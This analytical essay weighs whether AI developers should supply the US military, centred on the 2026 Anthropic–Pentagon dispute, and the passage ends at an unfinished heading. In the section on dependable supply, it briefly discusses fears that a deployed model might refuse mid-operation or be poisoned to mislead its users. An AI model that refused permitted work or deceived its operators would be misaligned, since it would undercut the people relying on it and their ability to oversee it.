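# Should AI Developers Refuse to Work with the US Military? The Harms of Withholding and the Risks of Misuse

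## What refusing would mean and how the US military gets advanced AI

The US military uses AI models for part of its intelligence analysis, war planning, cyber work and paperwork. A few private companies built these models, mainly for civilian customers. If every leading US developer stopped selling to the military, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) would receive no more frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available. An administration that wanted to use AI to track its critics, or to choose and attack targets without a person's approval, would lose the best tools for doing so. Analysts who look for signs of an attack on the United States and engineers who defend its networks would lose them too. The Pentagon would then turn to another supplier, perhaps one that is less careful about errors, while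 rival militaries kept whatever their own developers could give them. Supplying the military and refusing to supply it might each end in disaster, and nobody has a reliable estimate of which is more likely to do so.

A developer can supply the military and leave all limits to the law, supply it while barring some named uses, or refuse altogether. The choice became real in early 2026, when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company insisted on barring two uses. Most of the evidence on the subject comes from that dispute. Anthropic's position was closer to the second option than to refusal, though people often cite the dispute as a case of a company refusing to work with the military.

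### Four kinds of refusal

Four different acts go by the name of refusal, and evidence about one gets carried over to another much too easily.

A single firm could stop selling to the military, which would then buy from a competitor. No leading developer has done this by choice. The closest case is Anthropic, which did not want to leave. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company's "strong preference" was to continue serving the Pentagon.

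Anthropic barred certain uses of its model while selling it for nearly everything else. A firm that sets such limits is still a military supplier, but it can end up not supplying the military at all, because the buyer may decline the terms.

Staff can also refuse to work on a project that their employer has accepted. The best-known case is Project Maven, in which Google used machine learning to label objects in drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites it as an example of tension between a company's personnel and its management. Google let the contract lapse after protests in 2018, but it left only that project and is a large Pentagon supplier today. Employees have objected again in 2026, but as far as is publicly known, their objections have not stopped any work. Nossel's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports that OpenAI's staff sent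 a protest letter when their company took on business that Anthropic had lost. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic.

Last, all the leading US developers could refuse to supply the US military, which would be an industry-wide refusal. When a single firm leaves, the Pentagon has the burden of switching but ends up with a model of roughly the same quality. If all of them left, no such model would be on sale, so the Pentagon would have to use a weaker developer, build its own system, or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and use without the developer's consent. An industry-wide refusal could also prevent more misuse. A firm that leaves alone keeps its own product from being misused but does little to prevent misuse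 overall, as long as a competitor sells a similar product on looser terms.

### How a commercial model reaches the military

A model gets from a company's servers to a military user in several stages.

The first is usually a prototype contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed four of these, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Their contents were largely hidden until *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) published material from more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototype tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. All four agreements provided for information to pass both ways between the company and the military. Tools based on the prototypes now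 run on classified networks. At this stage the developer is helping the military build the tools, so its engineers' cooperation matters a good deal.

The next stage is the contractor's platform, because many military users reach a commercial model through another company's software. The fullest description of this arrangement is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts in Anthropic's suit against the government. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. This was four months before Anthropic got its prototype contract, so the stages don't always come in order. Defense contractors also built Claude into their own products or used it to make them. One of Anthropic's partners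 is Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, software that commanders use to follow a battlefield and select targets.

The model must also be available on the right network. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level", and Level 5 is the top grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Classified work has stricter requirements, and Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests.

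The last stage is the update, where military practice differs most from what a civilian customer would expect. A deployed Claude model does not change. Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users type, and it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which goes through the tests again. The court described the limits in Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "purely contractual", since the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

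If a developer refuses, its licence may end, but the copy on the military's network still runs, so the developer withholds only its next model. The military therefore loses little at first and more as the models it already holds fall behind. How fast they fall behind depends on the pace of the field. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the industry's leader changes every month and "maybe every week", as quoted by Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The evidence that deployed copies keep running comes from litigation over Claude, and other suppliers may keep more or less control over their models. The Intercept has one contract covering OpenAI's deployment on classified networks and is still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

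Amodei's statement listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations as military uses of the models. Targeting is the most contested use and the hardest to document. Michael confirmed that Claude had run on Maven until the Pentagon moved that work to other models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that she interpreted the July 2025 contracts to mean that company engineers would help build systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". Nossel reports that Claude was in use during the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic said in its legal complaint that the military relied on Claude in the attack on Iran. These accounts don't establish what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

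The military's use of AI for office work is far better documented. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial chatbots for unclassified tasks to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). They use it for tasks such as policy documents, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned filling out travel forms. The tools are worse than the civilian versions. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer what took four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the model to an inbox.

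Most military users of AI may well use it for clerical work, though the Pentagon publishes no breakdown. A company that bars the use of its AI in autonomous weapons can still support all of that work. An industry-wide refusal would end help with travel forms as well as targeting, so any assessment of its harms and benefits has to include both.

### From the 2025 contracts to the break with Anthropic

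The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the four prototype contracts on July 14, 2025, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The contracts were to produce "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering one question. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, as Albon (2025) noted at the time in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

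Anthropic looked like the favored supplier. Amodei described it as the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon had worked under the company's usage restrictions without calling them a security problem. A dispute began in the fall of 2025 over plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, citing civil liberties and the model's reliability.

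On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services. The term lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limit from the supplier. Amodei and Michael had been trading emails and draft wording since early December, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found these exchanges consistently respectful.

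The relationship broke down at a meeting on February 24, where Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept, and offered to help move the military to another provider.

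At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

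The courts have since split. In August, a federal judge in California held the government's measures unlawful, but in September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

Other developers quickly made deals with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced one within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had secured the guarantees Anthropic could not get, though Nossel describes them as OpenAI's own usage constraints rather than contractual protections. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft,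 OpenAI, SpaceX, NVIDIA and Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA. Oracle became the eighth the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The terms allow deployment "for lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's words (DefenseScoop, 2026).

### Who supplies the Pentagon in December 2026

As far as public reporting goes, the list of suppliers in early December 2026 is the one that stood in September.

| Supplier | Prototype contract, July 2025 | Classified-network agreement, May 2026 | Model on GenAI.mil |
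|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | ChatGPT |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Gemini |
| xAI, through SpaceX | Yes | Yes | Grok |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle, Reflection | No | Yes | None reported |
| Anthropic | Yes, since canceled | No | None |

The last column reflects a change on August 31, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven users now have ChatGPT and Grok.

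The military may still be using Anthropic's models. The California court cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Of the eight firms with classified agreements, OpenAI, Google and xAI supply the models that military users now choose between. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and NVIDIA matter to the Pentagon largely for cloud services and chips, even where they also train models. An industry-wide refusal would therefore depend mainly on OpenAI, Google and xAI, plus Anthropic, which would have to stay away even if a court or a new administration invited it back.

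The leading AI developers have never all refused to work with the US military. The closest case on record is Anthropic's refusal to permit two uses, while its main competitors kept supplying the Pentagon. Hegseth could be blunt with Anthropic in February because he had other vendors, and he told the company so. Had OpenAI, Google and xAI taken the same position that week, he would have had to give way, use compulsion or accept inferior models. Which he would have chosen is a matter of inference, as are the military consequences. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models of similar quality that were already on the market, which is weak evidence about how it would cope with losing ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok together.

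## The case for supplying the military without company limits

People who hold this position want Congress, the president and the courts to make the military's rules, and suppliers to add none of their own. On the day he broke with Anthropic, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to its models "for every LAWFUL purpose in defense of the Republic" (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*).

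Outside the Pentagon, the best-known advocates are Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril; Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar, who run Palantir; Amy Zegart, a foreign policy scholar at the Hoover Institution; and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. They don't all go equally far. Sankar has said only that working with the Pentagon is in the "national interest" and that he hopes Anthropic and the Pentagon resolve their dispute. Some also have money at stake. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, points out that Palantir's platform runs on other companies' models, so losing Claude would force it to rebuild its products mid-contract.

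Their arguments do not all count against the same thing. Some tell against selling with limits and some against refusing to sell.

### Who should decide how force is used

The argument from democratic authority runs as follows.

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials whom voters can elect and remove.
2. A company that sells to the military but forbids certain uses makes some of those decisions itself.
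3. Voters cannot elect or remove the company's executives.
4. Therefore the company should sell without conditions and leave the limits to the law.

In an X post reprinted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Luckey asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Zegart objected to one company, "elected by nobody", setting conditions on the government's most essential task. In The Washington Times (2026), Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, compared Anthropic with other military suppliers. He wrote that Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers during the Second World War and never asked to review the target lists, and that a baker who supplies a mess hall does not approve the rules of engagement.

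Luckey's best point is that even a limit that looks harmless gives power to whoever writes it. His example is a clause that forbids the military to target innocent civilians. Suppose an analyst asks a model to rank the trucks on a road as targets, and one driver is a farmer whom the enemy pays to haul ammunition twice a week. Someone has to decide whether the farmer is a civilian while hauling it and on the drive home, and whether a strike aimed at the truck targets the driver. If the company decides, its executives are helping to choose targets. If the Pentagon decides, the clause adds little, because the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians. Luckey finds the same problem in a ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defense, and asks whether a carrier group is defensive when it sits off the coast of a country that considers it a threat.

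This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't show that limits are illegitimate. The parties to any contract may read its words differently, and they can define terms in advance or go to court. The law needs interpreting too, and under an "any lawful use" term the government's own lawyers interpret it first. Thompson, who sides with Luckey, concedes that the National Security Agency has been "aggressive and creative" about what counts as legal surveillance. Anthropic also had much less power than the example implies, since the Pentagon applied the limits in each case and the company could only object later.

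The comparisons to Ford and the baker are also imperfect. Unlike a bomber, a model that ranks targets helps decide what to bomb. Manufacturers also state what their products cannot safely do, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly of this kind. But a pilot may exceed an aircraft's rated speed in an emergency, while a contractual ban has no such exception.

The main reply is that a supplier who refuses a sale does not reduce the government's authority. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) argues that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean both that elected leaders direct the military and that private citizens must give those leaders whatever they ask for. He says democracies need the first, but the second is closer to how China and North Korea work. *Should People Be Free To Deal With the Department of War?* (Henderson, 2026) answers Zegart by arguing that a young person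 who does not enlist, for fear of serving in a war they think is wrong, is not dictating anything to the army. Amodei himself had written that it was the department's "prerogative" to choose its contractors. Wiblin accepts that the Pentagon may reasonably end the contract and choose a supplier with fewer scruples, but he objects to it also punishing the company.

The argument from authority is therefore stronger against limits than against refusal. A firm that sells with limits wants a continuing say in how the military uses its product, which a firm that refuses to sell does not. Luckey applies the argument to refusal anyway. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes him as saying that anyone who wants defense companies to go beyond the law in choosing whom they work with wants a "corporatocracy". That conclusion also requires the premise that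 companies owe the government their work. Luckey seems to accept this premise, since he cited President Truman's order nationalizing the railroads, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People Who Don’t Think the Government*.

Wiblin's reply is a weaker defense of an industry-wide refusal, because a few executives could together block a policy that voters had chosen, at least for a time. Henderson would accept that result, since he thinks it is good that a government without enough volunteers cannot fight its war. Someone who cares mainly about control by elected officials has reason to be less comfortable with it. The government would keep its legal authority, though, and could build its own models or ask Congress for new powers.

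Congress is also the weak point in the Pentagon's own use of the argument. Gruber (2026), replying to Thompson, observed that Congress was absent from the dispute. Hegseth's demand left the limits to existing law, and Congress wrote much of that law before anyone could use AI to combine purchased records of people's movements and browsing into individual profiles. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* concludes that if the public finds such uses unacceptable, it should pass new restrictions. Thompson also wants new laws and stronger oversight, but until they exist, leaving the decision to elected leaders means in practice leaving it to the executive branch.

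### What the public thinks

Wiblin adds that voters favor company limits. In a March 2026 survey for The Economist, 44% of Americans said that AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25% said that the military should be able to use them however it wants. According to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how* (2026), Democrats favored company restrictions by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favored unrestricted military use by 47% to 24%.

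A Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults, taken just before the break, found more Republican support for company limits than YouGov did. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 43% of Republicans and 53% of all adults would let companies bar uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Morning Consult's question named those uses, while YouGov's summary describes a choice between company restrictions in general and free military use. That difference may explain some of the gap, and so may the president's attack on Anthropic between the two surveys.

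These results weaken the claim that company limits go against public opinion. They do not refute the argument from authority, which is about who has the right to decide, since a company could impose an unpopular limit as easily as a popular one. Neither survey's published results cover an industry-wide refusal, but the Morning Consult figures suggest it would be unpopular, since 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons, even if it never deploys them.

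### Thompson's argument from state power

Thompson calls Luckey's argument good and adds another that he calls "much more basic and brutal". Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally and argues that if AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons, its developer is building a power base that could rival the US military, which no state will tolerate inside its borders. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a "subservient position" and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president. Otherwise, he argues, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

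Wiblin answers that Thompson treats a prediction as a justification. Powerful governments often crush those who defy them, but that doesn't make it right. He also doubts that Thompson's theory explains what the US government did. A government that feared private companies holding power comparable to nuclear weapons would restrain the whole industry and ask Congress for legislation. The US government instead punished one company over contract terms and signed up its competitors, whose models would be just as dangerous by Thompson's reasoning. Wiblin does agree that AI's power probably justifies some kind of government intervention.

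Thompson's argument has been only moderately accurate as a prediction. The government did try to hurt Anthropic, but in the fall the company was still in business and fighting in court. Thompson says current models are not yet powerful enough to rival the military, so the conditions for testing his prediction may not exist yet. His reasoning applies to both limits and refusal, and most strongly to an industry-wide refusal, in which the companies would together withhold a decisive technology. Karp similarly predicts that an industry that takes people's white-collar jobs and also refuses to work with the military will be nationalized. Both forecasts give a developer a practical reason to consider what the government would do next, but not a moral reason to supply the military.

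### Whether a commander can depend on the tool

Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, relies mostly on an argument about dependable supply.

1. A commander who plans an operation around a tool must be able to count on it until the operation ends.
2. A maker that objects to some uses may alter the tool, build in refusals or withdraw it.
3. Therefore the military should not depend on a maker that keeps the right to object.

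Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and found "25 pages of terms and conditions" in Anthropic's contract. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that they barred the use of Claude even to plan a strike with bombs or missiles. During the negotiations he presented Anthropic with hypothetical scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base, too many for people to shoot down, but an AI system could destroy them with a laser. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away and no human can react in time. By Michael's account, Anthropic granted an exception for the drones and told him to call whenever he needed another. Anthropic has called that account "patently false".

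Whoever is right about the phone call, Michael has a good objection to governing by exceptions. He told reporters that he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years (SecurityWeek). This objection is strongest against the long list of bans he inherited. By February Anthropic had cut its list to two, and it is doubtful that the missile scenario counts against those. Luckey told the Hoover Institution (2026) that the AI that flies a fighter jet is "radically different" from a large language model. If the same is true of missile defense, a ban on using Claude there would do little to hinder the Pentagon.

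Michael's larger fear was losing the model in the middle of a fight. After the raid that captured Maduro, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role in it. Anthropic describes the exchange as routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a threat. Michael recalled thinking "what if this software went down" or "some refusal happened" in the next such operation (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Until then, Claude had been the only model cleared for classified work.

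The California court found that Anthropic had no means of switching off a deployed model, which addresses part of this fear. A refusal trained into the model is a more realistic danger, because the deployed copy would contain it and the Pentagon's tests before deployment might miss it. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it misled its users. A developer that had signed an "any lawful use" term could do the same, so this risk depends on who builds the model rather than on what the contract permits.

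Michael wanted several suppliers on identical terms: "I need redundancy." Robert Dees, a retired major general, thinks this falls short. *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026) argues that the Pentagon rents AI it does not control, and urges the government to develop open models that it can inspect and run without a company's permission. Dees's conclusion follows better from the premises than Michael's does, because if the problem is dependence on a private company, looser contracts reduce it only somewhat.

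So the argument from dependable supply is a good argument against vague limits, and against leaving after the military has come to rely on a product. It is weak against a clear limit that both sides know in advance, and weaker still against a firm that never sold to the military. Michael's remedy of a second supplier would not work if the whole industry refused, because the second supplier would leave along with the first.

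### What rivals will do

The argument from rivalry is the one most directly opposed to refusal.

1. China, Russia and Iran will build military AI and use it against the United States, whatever American companies do.
2. A democracy that fights with worse tools than its rivals invites attack.
3. Therefore American companies should give their military the best technology they have, with few restrictions.

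Karp states the first premise, that those countries will build such weapons, as fact. He told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, that he would favor "very heavy" legal constraints if he knew they would not. Since he believes they will, he wants the Pentagon to have "wide license". Sankar thinks the United States has already "lost deterrence" and must rebuild its defense industry to prevent future wars, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026). Luckey calls the estrangement between Silicon Valley and the military in the early 2010s a "national divorce" and a dangerous experiment for the country.

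How much military advantage frontier AI gives remains an open question. Even if the advantage is large, the argument counts heavily against an industry-wide refusal but much less against a refusal by one firm that competitors can replace. It counts against a limit on use only if the barred use would have made the country stronger. Surveillance of Americans does nothing to deter China, and Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, its two exceptions had not held back the military's adoption of its models.

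Karp accepts that last point. He told Mathews that he is "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and that Silicon Valley should form a consortium to impose them. This is hard to reconcile with Luckey's view that executives must not restrict an elected government. Karp's distinction between foreign and domestic use is also less clear than it looks, because the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon.

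### Lawful uses that are not safe

All these arguments for unrestricted supply assume that the law and the Pentagon's own judgment will prevent improper uses. But a legal use can still be reckless, for instance if a model makes too many errors for the task. Michael answers that the Pentagon already works under plenty of policies and safety qualification tests, but many of these are internal rules that officials can change without asking Congress.

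Hegseth set out to loosen them in the memorandum that ordered the "any lawful use" term. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and permission to run software on military networks. It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also calls for new models to reach the military within 30 days of public release, and tells officials to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the strategy, argues that it turns oversight into a "negotiable exception" while the new contract language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government.

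Defenders of unrestricted supply can reply that soldiers have the strongest interest in weapons that work, and that commanders know the dangers of delay better than any software company. Commanders do know more about the mission, but the developer usually knows more about how its model fails. It could tell the Pentagon which tasks the model cannot do reliably and leave the decision to the commander. If officials listened, this would address much of the concern about unreliable weapons, but not the concern about mass surveillance, where the danger is that the model works well.

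## The case for supplying it with limits

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts most of the argument from rivalry. He wants the United States and its allies to have stronger military AI than China, and he took Anthropic into classified work for that reason. But he also thinks a democratic government could use such AI against its own people, so he would sell it but prohibit some uses.

### Why arm a democracy and still hold something back

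In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace by itself. It could help either side in a conflict, and autocrats would benefit from better propaganda and surveillance. His best guess at a remedy was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep the key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its possibly temporary lead to gain "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share in the benefits of AI in return for their support. He hoped that even the adversaries would eventually accept that offer.

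The strategy requires close cooperation between AI companies and governments, so an industry-wide refusal would make it unworkable. It also relies on rivals accepting the bargain instead of racing harder. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that it is fundamentally flawed and against US security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

The 2024 essay said little about how a democracy might abuse its lead, but Amodei took up that danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. A government with capable enough AI could do without those people. Amodei worries most about four tools: fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, mass propaganda, and an AI strategist that advises a leader on how to gain power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most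 likely abuser and democracies with advanced AI second. Democracies have safeguards against using the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens, but a government that needs only a handful of people to run an operation may be able to get around them. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which sometimes attacks it. His rule is to use AI for national defense in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

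The rule is harder to apply. Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". He thinks autonomous weapons and AI strategists could help a democracy defend itself, so he asks for extreme care with them instead of a ban. The two limits Anthropic kept in its Pentagon contract don't match these categories, since they cover surveillance and autonomous weapons but not propaganda.

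### Different grounds for the two limits

Amodei objects to mass surveillance of Americans because he thinks it is wrong, however well the model does it. His February statement calls it "incompatible with democratic values". Yet much of it is legal. The essay gives the example of a government that records every conversation in public places, which would probably not violate the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but with AI an agency could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. On this view, Americans had some of their privacy only because spying on them took too much work, so no law was needed to prevent it.

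Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, is mostly that they don't work well enough yet. The February statement grants that they "may prove critical for our national defense". Hours after the break with the Pentagon, he said Anthropic was "not categorically against" them (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He feared a model would shoot a civilian or a friendly soldier, and said nobody had solved the basic unpredictability of AI models.

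Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven when Google's staff rebelled against it, agreed with him. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes Shanahan calling the two limits "reasonable" and the models behind chatbots "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons. His support is useful because he might have been expected to side with the Pentagon. But if he is right that the models are not ready for national security work in general, Anthropic should have had doubts about much of what it was selling.

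Amodei also objects to autonomous weapons because, even if they made no errors, they could let very few people control an army. He asked CBS to imagine 10 million drones controlled by one person or a small group. An ordinary army depends on many soldiers, any of whom can refuse an unlawful order. The essay describes the danger as too few "fingers on the button". Perfect reliability would make this danger worse, since the drones would carry out every unlawful order. The weapons limit is therefore partly about values, although people often summarize it as the limit about reliability and the other as the limit about values.

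### What would lift them

Anthropic would drop the weapons limit if the weapons became reliable and somebody other than the person in command could stop them. Amodei's essay suggests involving branches of government besides the executive in that oversight. Anthropic also offered to work on reliability by helping the Pentagon develop prototypes in a "sandbox", a closed test environment. Amodei told CBS News that the department wasn't interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the beginning.

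Amodei did not name an error rate or a test that such a weapon would have to pass. This weakens his position, because without a standard the Pentagon cannot know what would satisfy Anthropic, and the public cannot tell whether a change of mind is justified or commercial. His judgment was also about the models of February 2026, and a limit based on reliability needs to be reviewed with each new model. Amodei concedes that rivals may push Anthropic to move faster.

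Technical progress would not lift the surveillance limit. Amodei told CBS that the matter belongs to Congress in the long run and that Anthropic was keeping the limit only because Congress moves slowly. If Congress banned mass surveillance, Anthropic's clause would be redundant. What the company would do if Congress approved it after debate is less clear. Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date suggests that he would defer to a new one, but he also called mass surveillance an abuse of authority "even where it's technically legal", which suggests that he would not. The answer matters for the argument from democratic authority because a limit that lasts only until Congress acts is much easier to reconcile with elected government than a permanent veto.

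The CBS interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, also raised the concern that if AI keeps improving this fast, Congress will never catch up and the stopgap will last indefinitely. Amodei answered that Congress has to catch up only once, because the issues are few. That seems optimistic, since his own essay lists two other dangerous tools that the contract does not cover, and more capable models will probably create problems that nobody has listed.

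### When the buyer says no

A supplier can sell with limits only to a buyer who accepts them. The Pentagon told CBS that it had agreed to both restrictions in principle. Amodei replied that its draft wording undid these restrictions with phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". If the buyer can waive a limit whenever it likes, that limit restricts it no more than an "any lawful use" term would.

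The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, like Wiblin, thinks the Pentagon may reasonably decline terms like Anthropic's but may not punish the company for insisting on them. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that the Pentagon had already signed a contract containing the limits. By the essay's reasoning, a military that doesn't want such clauses should not sign them. It may not sign and then demand new terms, refuse to switch to another vendor, and threaten to destroy the company.

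This is a good defense of the company, but the Pentagon can still pursue the barred uses with a competitor's model. Preventing those uses requires competitors to set the same limits.

### The argument for common limits

Suppose Google would prefer that nobody sold AI for mass surveillance. If it expects OpenAI to accept the Pentagon's terms, then Google would lose a contract by refusing them and wouldn't prevent the surveillance. OpenAI can reason the same way about Google, so both may sign even though each would prefer that neither did. If each could rely on the other to refuse, the Pentagon would find it much harder to pressure either company by threatening to go to the other.

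In February 2026, staff at both companies described this pressure in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which said the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google and about half anonymous. The organizers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, had verified that all the signers were current employees. By March 10 the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same two limits on Gemini. The signers were a small fraction of the two workforces, and neither letter was binding.

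Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* made the same case to executives that week. It argued that because there are only a few frontier models, their makers have leverage over the Pentagon, "but only if it is exercised collectively". It also warned that if a company gives up its published limits for a large enough customer, people will not believe its next promise of restraint. Finally, it objected to "lawful" as a standard because the term's meaning depends on classified interpretations, and a supplier cannot check how the military uses a model on a secret network. That last objection is sound, but it applies to Anthropic's limits as well. A company that cannot check whether a use is lawful also has no way to tell whether it is mass surveillance, which is one reason to doubt how well such limits work in practice.

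Both the letter and the article called on the companies to refuse certain terms, not to stop working with the military. The signers wanted Google and OpenAI to keep withholding permission for two uses, and the Just Security article wanted access to frontier AI to come "with reasonable limits". The letter's text does not show that AI workers want their employers out of military work, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. If the plan had succeeded, the Pentagon would still have had the best models for intelligence analysis, planning, network defense and paperwork, which would have avoided most of the harm to security from an industry-wide refusal.

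A common limit has force only if the AI companies are willing to lose the Pentagon's business over it. If they all insisted on limits and the Pentagon rejected every one, the whole industry would end up refusing to work with the military, though no company had set out to do so. Executives who support common limits should therefore consider whether they could accept that outcome.

Events did not test the argument properly. Just Security noted that xAI had reportedly agreed to unrestricted classified use of Grok before Anthropic's deadline, so the Pentagon already had one willing supplier. On February 27, Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that the company hoped to enforce them partly through technical safeguards. OpenAI's leaders may have believed the deal they announced after Anthropic's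 break with the Pentagon protected the same limits by other means, but they did not make Anthropic's inclusion a condition of signing.

### The charge of selective ethics

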